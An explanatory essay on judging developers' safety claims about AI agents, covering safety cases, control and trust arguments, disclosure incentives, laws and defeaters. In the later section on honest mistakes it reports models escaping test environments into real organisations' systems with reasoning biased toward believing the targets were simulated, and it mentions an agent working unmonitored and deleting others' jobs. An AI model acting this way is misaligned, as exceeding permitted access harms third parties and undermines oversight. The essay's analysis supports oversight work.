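# How Much Confidence to Place in a Developer's Own Safety Claims About an AI Agent Deployment

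## What a developer claims about an agent deployment

An AI agent is a software system, usually built on a large language model, that carries out tasks by running programs, editing files, sending messages or filling in forms on websites. It often takes many steps in a row without a person directing each one. Companies that build agents also publish claims about how safe they are to deploy. Typically, a company claims that the safeguards around its agent keep the risk of serious harm low, and has itself gathered the evidence, written the argument and graded it. Safety engineers have long had to decide how far to believe similar claims about reactors and aircraft, and some of their methods also apply to agents. To use those methods, a reader first needs to know exactly what the company is claiming.

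### Agents and the measures around them

In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) surveyed 30 widely used products and set four conditions for calling a product an agent. It must do most of its work without a person steering, though it may still need one for critical decisions. It must also pursue a broad goal through at least three tool calls of its own, cope with vague instructions, and be able to change things in its environment. This last condition makes safety claims about agents harder than safety claims about chatbots, because an agent can do harm directly, whereas a chatbot mostly does harm when somebody acts on what it wrote. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gives some small real examples in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). In one, Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should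 not have. Anthropic judged the real-world impact of the cases it had found to be minimal.

An *agent deployment* is an AI system in use, with tools and permissions that let it act, together with the people, software and rules around it. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar boundary, which includes the models, the ordinary software and the humans, down to the contractors who review flagged outputs. A result about a model does not automatically hold for an agent built on it. Leon Staufer says in the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* that safety-critical behaviour comes from the agent's planning, tools, memory and policies as well as from the underlying model. Yet only four of the 30 agents in the study's index came with safety evaluations of the agent itself.

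Often one company, the *developer*, builds the model and another, the *deployer*, puts an agent based on it to use, though the same company may do both. Nearly all the agents that Staufer and colleagues indexed run on three families of models (GPT, Claude and Gemini), so many deployers depend on another company's claims about their agent's central component.

The measures are familiar from other kinds of security: permissions limit what the agent can reach, people or other software monitor what it does, some actions require a person's approval, and someone can shut the agent down. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) separates measures that block an action, such as sandboxing (running the agent in a sealed-off environment) and review of code changes, from monitoring that happens after the fact. Later monitoring helps only if someone can still undo the damage.

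Governments have also started to advise deployers. In May, the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2026) issued joint guidance on adopting agents carefully with other agencies from the US, Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand. TechInformed lists its five risk areas as privilege, design and configuration, behaviour, structure, and accountability. Most of these risks come from the deployment and would not show up in a test of the model alone.

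### Control, inability and trust

*Control adequacy* is the claim that the measures around an agent are enough to keep serious harm unlikely even if the agent misbehaves. A developer who makes this claim has to grant, for the sake of argument, that the agent might try to do damage, and then show that it would fail or that someone would catch it in time. Clymer and colleagues use a strong version of this assumption, in which some of the models and users are pursuing their best available strategy for causing a catastrophe. A red team (testers who play the attacker) tries to list those strategies and show that they fail against the existing measures.

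An *inability* claim needs no measures at all. The developer argues that the model could not cause the harm even on unmonitored servers with plenty of computing power. The usual evidence is a set of substitute tasks that anything capable of the real harm ought to manage, and which the model fails even after training aimed at making it succeed. A *trustworthiness* claim grants that the model could do the harm and holds that it won't, because it reliably behaves as intended. Here the evidence is good behaviour across a wide variety of circumstances, plus some reason to expect the behaviour to last once the model is in use. (Clymer and colleagues add deference, where credible AI advisers vouch for the system. The nearest thing to it in practice may be the section of Anthropic's August report in which Claude reviews the risk assessment.)

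These claims fail for different reasons, so it helps to distinguish them. An inability claim expires when a more capable model arrives. A trustworthiness claim fails if good behaviour in tests does not carry over to real work. A control claim fails if the measures have a hole, or if the agent is better at finding holes than the testers were. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025), a framework for one class of harms, argues that control claims assume the red team's attacks are at least as good as any the system could devise, which becomes hard to justify once the system is comparable to human experts. On that view, inability and control arguments both work only temporarily, and developers of sufficiently advanced systems will have to argue that their systems are trustworthy. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) makes a similar forecast but warns that, at the time, well-established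 methods existed only for inability arguments.

Developers now mix all of these. In its August report, Anthropic makes eight main claims about misalignment (roughly, aims or habits at odds with what the developer intended). One is an inability claim, that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Another is a trust claim, that severe misalignment which is both unknown and pervasive is "very unlikely". The control claims are that catastrophic harm is "likely to be mitigated" if the company knows about the misalignment or it appears only in certain contexts, but only "somewhat likely to be mitigated" if it is unknown and pervasive. A control claim would be most useful in the unknown, pervasive case, and there Anthropic claims rather little for its measures, so the low overall rating seems to rely on trust. Anthropic does not claim that its safeguards would hold whatever the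 model was like.

### How a safety case is built

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) reports that the British nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965. It has since spread to cars, healthcare and high-rise buildings. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both refer to safety cases in their safety frameworks.

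Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) define three parts of a safety case in their templates for autonomous systems. Claims are assertions about a property of the system, evidence is the factual basis, and arguments are the reasoning that links the evidence to the claim. The *top-level claim* is the conclusion that the whole case is meant to support. A claim like "the system is adequately safe" is too vague for any test to support or refute, so the writer breaks it into sub-claims, and keeps dividing those until evidence can bear on each one directly.

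Suppose a company has built a coding agent and lets it change the company's own internal software. The company claims that for six months the agent will cause no serious unauthorised harm. It rests the claim on five sub-claims:

1. The agent's permissions exclude every sensitive system.
2. Monitoring covers all of the agent's activity.
3. Monitoring flags serious misconduct often enough.
4. Staff respond before harm becomes irreversible.
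5. The tests represent the agent as deployed.

The company is invented, but the arrangement is ordinary. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) describes heavy internal use of the model Claude Opus 4.6 for coding and other agentic work, including in settings without a human operator.

The sub-claims depend on one another. To prevent permanent damage, the monitor must cover the agent's activity, recognize misconduct in it and flag it promptly, and someone must respond in time. The claim about the tests supports the rest, because the company presumably knows its detection rate and response time from those tests. The overall claim is also limited to six months, a period Clymer and colleagues call the deployment window, and extending it would require a new assessment.

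A conclusion may also fail to follow from its sub-claims, even if they are all true. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) examines a hypothetical claim, much like the one about staff response, that a developer can detect a new type of cyberattack and take its AI offline within seven days. The paper splits this into three activities: monitoring for incidents, revising the safety case and carrying out an emergency protocol. Even if the developer can do all three promptly, the seven-day claim doesn't follow unless each activity starts as soon as the previous one ends, so the paper states that assumption as a separate claim that a reviewer can challenge. The evidence for the emergency protocol is a successful test, which must be supported by a further claim that the test resembled real conditions. If managers under pressure to keep the system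 online would ignore the protocol, the test is much weaker evidence than it seemed. Safety engineers call a reason for doubt like this a defeater.

Feakins and colleagues think AI developers use the term "safety case" but leave out much of the method. In older industries, engineers maintain a safety case from the start of development until they retire the system. AI developers mostly argue, once the model exists, that testers found nothing bad enough to stop its release. Feakins and colleagues point out that aircraft are safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout their development, not because the test planes didn't crash. Their criticism applies only partly to the coding agent, because a control claim deliberately excludes the agent's training, which it assumes may have failed. But the company had to design the permissions and the monitoring, and none of the five sub-claims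 covers how carefully it did so.

Most of what developers publish isn't called a safety case. A *system card* accompanies the release of a model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, for instance, consists largely of evidence from a wide variety of evaluations that the company ran before release. A *risk report* is closer to a safety case. Anthropic publishes one every three to six months, and it covers the safeguards as well as the models, presents an argument and ends with an overall rating for each type of risk. The remaining difference is that a safety case concerns one use in one setting, while Anthropic describes its report as an assessment of the company's activities as a whole. Someone who wants to know whether the measures around a particular agent are sufficient may have to infer the answer from a claim about all the company's measures together.

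### Risk and confidence

In February 2026 Anthropic rated the risk of sabotage by its models "very low but not negligible". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that by August the company had raised its broad estimate for misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. Both ratings describe the level of risk, which is separate from *confidence*, used here to mean the degree of belief that a claim is true.

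Barrett and colleagues explain the difference between a claim and confidence in that claim with a weather forecaster who announces that tomorrow will be sunny. Past records show that when this forecaster says "sunny", it is sunny 19 times in 20. If the record is a fair guide to the future, a listener can be 95% confident in the forecast. The 95% describes how reliable the forecasting is and is not part of the forecast. Even when the forecast is itself a probability, such as a 10% chance of rain, a listener can still ask how far to trust the 10%. Unlike the forecaster, developers of new agents have no long record of earlier six-month claims to check against what happened.

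In practice, a reviewer can accept a developer's risk rating without being fully confident in the argument for it. METR, an AI evaluation group, agreed with Anthropic's February rating of sabotage risk but found several of the supporting sub-claims weak (METR, 2026).

Barrett and colleagues treat the belief that a deployed system will be safe as a function of both quantities, without fixing the function. Elementary probability supplies a simple version. Say the developer claims a risk of *r*, the reader gives the claim a probability *c* of being right, and the reader thinks the risk would be *q* if the claim were wrong. The reader's own estimate of the risk is then

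$$c \cdot r + (1 - c) \cdot q$$

The following figures for the coding agent are invented. The company claims a 0.1% chance of serious unauthorised harm in six months, the reader is 90% confident in the claim, and the risk if the claim is wrong is 5%. The total risk is 0.09% (90% of 0.1%) plus 0.5% (10% of 5%), or about six times what the company stated. If the company lowered its claim to zero risk and the reader's confidence stayed the same, the total would still be 0.5%. At that level of confidence, better support for the existing number would reduce the total far more than a lower number would.

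Claiming more can also lower the confidence a claim deserves. Barrett and colleagues compare the claim that a system poses no cyber risk at all with the claim that the probability of harm above a certain number of dollars or deaths is no more than some percentage. The second claim is true whenever the first is, so on the same evidence it deserves at least as much confidence, and usually more. The coding-agent company could likewise weaken "no serious unauthorised harm" to "no serious unauthorised harm that staff cannot reverse within a day". One serious incident that engineers repaired in an afternoon would refute the original claim but not the weaker one. However, the weaker claim also rules out less, and a company could keep weakening it until it was nearly certain but useless. High confidence is therefore only worth having in a claim that still rules out the harms the reader cares about.

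### Who has to decide

Executives at a developer or regulator, who may have little technical background, decide whether to approve a deployment. Barrett and colleagues devote one section of their paper, which is mostly about methods for building and checking safety cases, to informing these executives. They want executives to receive the level of confidence along with the claim, in plain and preferably visual form. They also advise giving the chance of failure rather than the chance of success, because people tend to be more careful when told there is a 10% chance that something goes wrong than when told there is a 90% chance that nothing does.

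Customers often have little information when they decide whether to let an agent into their own systems. Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 135 of the 240 safety-related entries in their index. Regulators have trouble hiring people who can check a technical argument, and Barrett and colleagues cite a figure that under 1% of new American AI PhDs go into government. Standards for car electronics and aircraft software set how much assurance a given level of risk requires. Regulators had no such standard for frontier AI when Barrett and colleagues wrote, so developers decided for themselves how much assurance was enough, even though a decision requires more confidence when more harm is at stake.

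The public rarely gets a say in individual deployments, although some of the harms described in these reports would affect people who never used the product. The public has to judge by the published text, and Anthropic redacted all but the title of one appendix in its February report.

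## How much a developer's own word adds

Suppose the company with the coding agent publishes one sentence saying that the safety measures around its agent are adequate. It gives no test results, and nobody outside the company has checked them. The company knows more about its agent than any reader does, but it also makes money if readers believe it. Its statement is still evidence, but it deserves less weight than it would if the company had nothing to gain. How much less depends on whether the company would have published the same sentence if the measures were inadequate.

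### Weighing the statement

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, turns this into arithmetic. Write $A$ for "the measures are adequate" and $S$ for "the developer states that they are". Then

$$\frac{P(A \mid S)}{P(\text{not } A \mid S)} = \frac{P(A)}{P(\text{not } A)} \times \frac{P(S \mid A)}{P(S \mid \text{not } A)}$$

The reader starts with some odds that the measures are adequate and multiplies them by the last fraction, the *likelihood ratio*. This ratio is how often a developer in this position would say "adequate" if the measures were adequate, divided by how often it would say so if they were not.

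Take a reader who starts at even odds. If the developer would say "adequate" 95% of the time when it was true and 80% of the time when it was false, the ratio is about 1.2, and the reader's belief rises from 50% to only about 54%. If the developer would say it just 10% of the time when it was false, the ratio is 9.5 and belief rises to about 90%. The published sentence is identical in both cases. (These percentages are invented.)

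In the earlier example, the company claimed a 0.1% risk, and the reader put the risk at 5% if that claim was wrong. With 50% confidence in the claim, the reader would estimate the risk at about 2.6%. The weak statement lowers that estimate to 2.3%, and the strong one lowers it to about 0.6%.

How much a developer's claim adds depends almost entirely on the bottom of the fraction, which is how often developers with bad measures make the same claim. They may make it because they are lying or because they are mistaken. A developer with good measures will almost always make it, and raising the 95% to 100% in the weak case would add about one percentage point to the reader's belief.

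Suppose 60% of developers with inadequate measures haven't noticed the problem, and half of the 40% who have noticed claim adequacy anyway. Then 80% make a false claim, as in the weak case. If every developer became honest, that share would fall to 60%, and the reader's belief after hearing "adequate" would rise only from 54% to 61%. If half of those who noticed still lied but only 10% missed the problem, 55% would make a false claim, and belief would rise to 63%. Getting the rate of false claims down to 10% requires both lying and missed problems to become rare.

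### What a false statement costs

California's SB 53, reproduced in the AGORA archive of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), prohibits developers of frontier models from making "a materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from those models or how they manage it. Frontier models are those trained using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Large developers, defined as those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, must also publish a safety framework and may not mislead anyone about whether they follow it. A large developer that breaks these rules faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the state's attorney general can sue to collect. The penalty clause names only large developers, so smaller ones that make prohibited statements don't face this penalty.

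The ban is narrow. A "catastrophic" risk is a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. The law probably wouldn't cover a false announcement by the coding-agent company that its agent could never wipe a customer's database. The ban also exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances. Some exemption of this sort seems necessary, since without one developers would publish as little as possible. But it means that the penalty applies to lying and carelessness, and hardly at all to honest mistakes.

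The fines are also small. A single maximum fine of $1 million is under 0.2% of annual revenue for any company large enough to receive it. A company that expected to earn an extra $100 million by launching a product a few months early wouldn't be deterred by that fine, even if it were certain to pay it. According to a California State Assembly analysis, legislators lowered the maximum from $10 million and added the good-faith exemption while revising the bill.

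New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The amending bill (New York State Senate, 2026) contains the same ban and exemption in nearly the same words. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The earlier version allowed $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

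The European Union can impose larger fines, though mainly for statements made to regulators. Under its AI Act, the European Commission has since August 2026 been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. One ground is giving the Commission incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in answer to a formal request. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, the maximum would be $300 million. This protects the regulator's information more directly than the public's, because public claims such as blog posts are not answers to formal requests.

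To deter lying, a fine has to be likely as well as large. The California law may deter more than its penalties suggest, because a lie may leave a witness and a document that could expose it. The law protects employees who assess, manage or address the risk of "critical safety incidents" as part of their job when they report a violation of the law or a substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Critical safety incidents include a loss of control that injures a single person. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous internal channel for reports. A developer may redact its published documents to protect trade secrets or security, but must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years.

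Enforcement is still uncertain. In February, Fortune (2026) reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed OpenAI had broken SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, called the alleged violation especially embarrassing because the law requires little more than adopting a voluntary safety plan and being honest about it. In November the state's attorney general sued OpenAI. The California Attorney General's Office's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) alleges that the company misled the public and knowingly developed and tested advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. No court has yet ruled on these allegations, but such a suit can seriously damage a company's credibility whatever the outcome.

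A developer that expects to publish another risk report in a few months has a reason to protect its credibility, but reputation only deters falsehoods that are likely to come out. If a company overstates how well its monitoring works, and the agent happens not to misbehave for two years, nobody finds out. These reports are mostly about rare and severe harms, for which a reader should expect a long period without incidents whether the safety measures are mediocre or good.

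### Statements that nobody can check

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyzes what a speaker can convey when it faces no penalty for anything it says and the listener can't verify any of it. In the paper's best-known example, the speaker knows a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely beforehand, and sends a message about it to the listener, who then acts. If the speaker is a developer and the listener is a reader of its safety claims, the number can stand for how much trust the deployment deserves. The reader wants to place exactly that much trust in it, but the developer wants the reader to place a fixed amount more. That fixed amount is the developer's bias.

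In this setting, readers can rely on a developer's vague reports but not its precise ones. If readers took precise numbers at face value, the developer would add its bias to each one, readers would learn to subtract the bias, and the developer would add more. With a bias of 0.1, the most informative arrangement has two messages. Developers whose deployments deserve less than 0.3 say "not ready" and all others say "adequate". A reader who hears "adequate" learns only that the number is between 0.3 and 1, and so estimates 0.65, the midpoint.

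A developer can have good reason to admit that it is "not ready". Consider a developer at 0.2 that would like readers to trust it at 0.3. If it said "adequate", readers would trust it at 0.65, which is 0.35 more than it wants. If it says "not ready", they trust it at 0.15, which is only 0.15 less than it wants, so it tells the truth. A real developer might not want too much trust because customers would then give the agent work that it fails at in public. But the developer has this reason to be honest only if its bias is small. Once the bias reaches 0.25, no message carries any information, and readers should ignore what the developer says. The same is true if the developer wants as much trust as it can get.

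A developer's unverifiable claims can sometimes separate bad deployments from tolerable ones, but they are poor at fine distinctions, such as that between a "very low" and a "low" risk rating. If the developer's word is the only evidence for that difference, it shouldn't move a reader much. A change to a worse rating deserves more weight, because developers are biased toward understating risk. When Anthropic raised its misalignment rating in August, it had little to gain by exaggerating.

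### Silence about facts that could be shown

Experts can check much of what readers want to know, at least in principle. For example, if a developer has a test report on its monitor, an expert who sees the report can judge it. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) and *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) study sellers who can withhold such facts but can't fake them. Both papers find that a seller's silence should count heavily against it.

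Suppose five developers have each measured the share of misconduct their monitors catch, and the results are 90%, 70%, 50%, 30% and 10%. If none of them publishes, a customer who knows the spread will assume the average, 50%, for each. The developer with 90% does better by publishing. The remaining four now average 40%, so the developer with 70% publishes as well. That leaves an average of 30%, so the developer with 50% publishes, and then the one with 30%. This process, which economists call unravelling, ends with only the worst developer silent, and the customer can work out its score anyway.

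This process runs to the end only if several conditions all hold. Publishing must cost almost nothing. If it costs the equivalent of 25 points on a developer's score, the developer with 50% stays silent, because publishing would leave it with the equivalent of 25 while the silent group still averages 30. Customers must also know that a silent developer has run the test, since one that never ran it will be silent too. The results must be hard to fake, which again depends on the penalties. Finally, customers must draw the inference from silence and act on it. If they buy regardless, even the best developer has no reason to publish.

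The latest AI Agent Index gives some idea of how far unravelling has gone. Staufer and colleagues found no internal safety results for 25 of its 30 agents, and no information about third-party testing for 23. They could document third-party testing only for Claude, ChatGPT and OpenAI's Codex. Nine agents had published capability test scores, often without any safety results, so their developers were willing to publish results about what the product could do.

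Some companies announce that they have done safety work but leave out the results. HubSpot reports that its Breeze agents went through penetration testing, in which hired experts try to break in, but it doesn't disclose the method or findings. Perplexity has published research on defending against malicious instructions hidden in web pages, but Staufer and colleagues found no safety evaluation of its browser agent, Comet. These disclosures show that someone at each company was thinking about security, but they provide little evidence about whether the agents are secure.

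Safety information was also missing more often for enterprise and browser agents than for chat products. It was missing for 66% of the safety entries on enterprise agents and 60% of those on browser agents, compared with 44% for chat products. Browser agents and deployed enterprise agents tend to run with the least human involvement. Individual agents ranged from Claude Code, which had public information for all eight safety entries, to the agents from Moonshot AI and Manus, which had it for one each.

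An empty entry in the index means that the researchers found nothing public, so the company may still have run a test. They gave companies four weeks to correct the record, and only four of the 30 supplied substantive comments. The index also stops at the end of 2025, just before SB 53 took effect, so it mostly covers what developers chose to disclose. The law now requires large frontier developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A company that builds an agent on someone else's model may not have to publish any of this.

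By the economists' argument, embarrassment should have led the companies that are silent in the index to disclose, but it hasn't. Some of the silence probably comes from companies that never tested their agents, and so have no bad result to hide but also nothing to support a claim of adequacy. Some of it has respectable reasons. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that many details about safety and security are legitimately confidential and take an expert to interpret. The rest may simply be because customers aren't pressing companies to disclose.

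How much a developer's silence should lower a reader's confidence therefore depends on how often other developers disclose. Suppose, hypothetically, that half of developers have good results and half have bad, and that 75% of those with good results and 90% of those with bad results stay silent. Overall silence is then about 83%, close to the 25 out of 30 in the index. Silence would be weak evidence of bad results, lowering the probability that a developer's results are good only from 50% to about 45%. If disclosure were normal, and only 20% of developers with good results stayed silent, the same silence would lower that probability to 18%. A regulator, or a customer with buying power, can make silence more informative by making disclosure routine.

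For now, reading a typical agent's safety page leaves a reader about as confident in the agent's safety as they were before. If the agent has broad permissions and no published tests, that confidence shouldn't be very high.

### Honest mistakes

Fines and market pressure do little about a developer that is sincere but wrong. Anthropic was a well-documented example in 2026. On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and reached the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Anthropic then searched its own records for similar incidents, reviewing 141,006 evaluation runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. It found three incidents in which models had got into the systems of real organisations.

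Anthropic published this on July 30. The models had been working on hacking exercises and had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access. According to Xinhua's *Anthropic discloses real-world cyber evaluation incidents involving AI models* (2026), a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that supplied the exercises, had left the internet connection open. Anthropic found no evidence of lasting harm or of stolen or exposed sensitive information.

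In September Anthropic published a longer account that corrected the number of incidents. The July search had relied on an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts, and it had missed some. Staff came across the missing transcripts in August while preparing files for the outside evaluator METR, and found a fourth incident in them. It dated from January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

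Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. A first pass looked for signs of internet access and flagged 9.2 million of them, which Claude reviewed in a second pass. This turned up the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity. (The four do not include an incident that the UK's AI Security Institute reported from its own testing of Claude Mythos 5.)

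The September account also changed the explanation. In July, Anthropic had described the incidents as closer to operational failures, in which the models seemed to attack real targets because they thought the targets were part of the exercise. After more analysis, the company concluded that the models' reasoning had been biased towards that belief despite considerable evidence against it, and that their behaviour was reckless. Anthropic wrote that it should not have based such strong claims on what Claude said it believed.

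There is no sign that Anthropic lied in July. It was hurrying to tell people, and it got one number and one diagnosis wrong. A good-faith exemption exists for statements like that. But a reader who asked only whether the company was being honest would have correctly concluded that it was, and would still have come away with the wrong number and a milder view of the models than the evidence supported.

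It is hard to say how much better the second search was. The first found three of the four incidents Anthropic now knows about, and the second found all four. But the people who designed the second search already knew what those incidents looked like, so its success is weak evidence that it would catch an unfamiliar one. It also covered more than 3,000 times as many transcripts, and finding no fifth incident among them is real evidence that few of this type remain.

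For a claim that controls are adequate, the delay matters more than the miscount. The January incident went undiscovered for about seven months. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a long commentary on Anthropic's August report, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) objects to the idea that the company's automated monitoring would catch seriously misbehaving models. He points out that the company did not notice models breaking into real systems until events at OpenAI prompted it to look back.

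Anthropic responds that its monitoring has improved. It reports that its new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour when tested on the incidents, but that a different set of new monitors, which review activity afterwards, would have missed the most serious incident. Readers have better grounds to believe the reported failure than the reported success, although both come from the same Anthropic document.

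### What developers know, and what they volunteer

Readers can discount a developer's claims too heavily. A developer has the logs, the model and the people who built the safeguards, so its view of its own systems is often the best informed. No outsider could have searched 481 million transcripts without the developer's help. Developers also sometimes publish findings that plainly hurt them. Lawyers give extra weight to admissions against interest, and the likelihood ratio explains why. A company whose monitoring had worked would almost never announce that it had failed, so readers can more or less believe a company that does.

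The July disclosure has some of this quality. Xinhua reported that two of the three affected organisations had not known that anyone had been in their systems until Anthropic told them, so the company might well have stayed silent without being found out. California's SB 53 probably didn't require it to report either, because the law generally defines a critical safety incident as one involving death, injury or catastrophic harm, or a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that raises catastrophic risk. Anthropic deserves slightly less credit because its disclosure came nine days after OpenAI's, when people were bound to wonder about other developers.

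Mowshowitz writes that he was wrong to be sceptical of Anthropic's regular risk reports. The August report describes several failures that he thinks the company had no obligation to reveal. In one, conversations from an outside supplier of human feedback, some 133 million exchanges, ran for almost a year without the filters that block help with biological weapons. In another, an employee's agents worked unmonitored with access to very sensitive resources, and the problem surfaced only because an agent deleted some other jobs, apparently by accident. Mowshowitz found this rate of mistakes no worse than he would have guessed and called the report "a moderately positive update overall", provided that Anthropic was not "silently omitting the worst of it".

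The safety argument itself, however, made him modestly less confident that the risk was low, because he assumed that Anthropic had put forward the best case it could find and he had expected a stronger one. He was inclined to call the risk "medium". A reader can trust an author more after reading a report and still become less convinced of its conclusion. If a company seems candid, that is a reason to believe its bad news, which here was about safeguards that had not worked. Its candour is not evidence that the measures are adequate.

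His proviso is the difficult part, because a developer with ten failures could publish the five mildest and get credit for openness. A reader can partly check for this by asking whether a disclosed failure was damaging and whether it would have come out anyway. Beyond that, somebody has to see what the developer left out. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for outside audits of AI companies, and only at the highest can the auditor rule out material deception by the company. They put the best current practice at the lowest level and judged in January that the top two were not yet feasible, so nobody can yet fully settle whether Anthropic left out its worst failures.

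Weaker checks still change what a developer says, because they give it a reason to check more carefully before making claims. The fourth incident came to light while Anthropic's staff were preparing the files for someone else to read, before METR began investigating.

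## Finding and removing reasons for doubt

Even honest developers can overrate the safety of their own agents. People trying to show that a system is safe tend to notice evidence that it is and explain away evidence that it isn't, which is called confirmation bias. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, raised this objection to safety cases in 2011. She recommended that engineers try to show that the system is unsafe instead.

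The company with the coding agent could easily fall into the same habit. Its engineers might collect 200 successful tests, a favourable design review and several months without an incident. This evidence would support the claim that the safety measures are adequate, but it wouldn't prompt anyone to check whether the agent still has an old password that nobody deleted.

The bias has contributed to accidents. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, concluded that the people preparing the aircraft's safety case had assumed it was safe anyway, because it had flown successfully for about 30 years.

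### Three kinds of defeater

Most safety arguments are reasonable but not conclusive, so new information can overturn them. The philosopher John Pollock called such information a *defeater* and described two kinds. A *rebutting* defeater is a reason to think the conclusion is false. An *undercutting* defeater is a reason to doubt that the conclusion follows from the premises, without being a reason to think it is false. Henry Prakken later drew attention to *undermining* defeaters, which are reasons to doubt the premises. *Toward a Theory of Assurance Case Confidence* (Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, 2012) brought all three together for use on safety cases.

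*Eliminative Induction* (Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, 2013) illustrates three kinds of defeater with the argument that Tweety can fly because Tweety is a bird. If Tweety is a penguin, that is a rebutting defeater, because the conclusion is false. If Tweety is a bat, that is an undermining defeater, because the premise is false, even though bats can fly. If Tweety is a chick of a species that flies, that is an undercutting defeater, because the premise is true but the conclusion is uncertain, since the rule that birds can fly doesn't cover birds that are too young.

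For example, the company claims that monitoring flags serious misconduct by the coding agent often enough. Its evidence is a test in which the monitor flagged 190 of 200 staged cases.

- A rebutting defeater would be the discovery that the agent did serious damage 20 times last month and the monitor flagged only five of them. The claim is then false, whatever the test found.
- An undermining defeater would be that the scoring script counted any flag raised during a session, including flags on harmless actions. The true figure might be well below 190, although the monitor could still be good enough.
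- An undercutting defeater would be that the testers staged only crude misconduct. The figure of 190 is correct, but it may not apply to an agent that misbehaves more subtly.

The company's response should depend on the reason for doubt. If somebody rebuts the claim, the company has to improve the monitor or withdraw the claim. If the scoring script was faulty, it only has to score the test again. If the staged cases were too crude, it needs a harder test.

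Authors use these labels differently. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) and *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) use only rebutting and undercutting defeaters. Bloomfield and Rushby count weak evidence as undercutting. In one of their examples, a tool judges test results, but engineers had validated it only on an earlier version of the system. Goodenough and colleagues class a very similar problem, a review of an outdated design, as undermining. Keeping "undercutting" for faults in the step from evidence to claim is more useful to a reviewer, because good records can often settle whether a test result is accurate but can't show that an accurate result applies to the agent in use.

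### Eliminative argumentation

Francis Bacon proposed in 1620 that people establish a scientific theory by refuting the reasons it might be false. L. Jonathan Cohen, a twentieth-century British philosopher, developed this into a way of grading how well supported a hypothesis is. From 2012 to 2015, Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein adapted it for safety cases at the Software Engineering Institute, a research centre at Carnegie Mellon University. Their method became known as *eliminative argumentation*. *Confidence About Evidence and Its Role in an Argument* (Goodenough, 2015) defines confidence as "absence of doubt", so removing doubts increases confidence.

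Under this method, a successful test raises confidence only if it removes a particular reason for doubt. A company that reports 200 successful tests therefore has to explain which possible faults in the agent those tests would have revealed.

With the coding agent's monitor as the example, the method goes like this:

1. State the claim so that it is either true or false. "Monitoring is good" won't do, but "the monitor flags at least 90% of serious misconduct" will.
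2. Before looking for support, ask what would show that the claim is false. Each answer is a rebutting defeater, which by convention starts with "unless". The company lists two: unless the monitor misses more than 10% of staged misconduct, and unless it has missed more than 10% of serious misconduct in real use.
3. Look for evidence that removes each doubt. Against the doubt about staged misconduct, the company offers its test, in which the monitor caught 95%. Against the doubt about real use, it offers two months of incident records that show no missed cases.
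4. Doubt the evidence. These undermining defeaters start with "but", as in "but the incident records are incomplete".
5. Write down the rule that leads from the evidence to the claim, and doubt that too. For the test, the rule is roughly "if the monitor flags at least 90% of staged misconduct, it flags at least 90% of real misconduct". People usually leave such rules unstated, and many look much weaker once someone has written them out.
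6. Repeat the process on anything the company offers in reply to these doubts.

Anyone can doubt the reply to a doubt, so in principle this process could go on forever. Goodenough and colleagues stop when a point is so obvious that no further doubt about it is credible. Shahandashti, Belle and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases*, describe two labels for these end points. "Assumed OK" means the case's author regards the answer to a doubt as obvious. "Is OK" means a rule is true by definition, so nothing could undercut it. An outside reader should look hard at every "assumed OK", because the author has relied on their own judgement there instead of giving an argument.

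The company ends up with five specific doubts about its monitor:

| Doubt | Kind | Can the company remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| But the test used an older version of the monitor | Undermining | Yes. The test log shows the current version. |
| But the scoring script counted flags on harmless actions | Undermining | Yes. Two engineers rescored all 200 cases by hand. |
| Unless the staged misconduct was easier to spot than real misconduct | Undercutting | No |
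| But the incident records are incomplete | Undermining | Yes. They match a separate system log. |
| Unless the agent hardly misbehaved in those two months | Undercutting | No |

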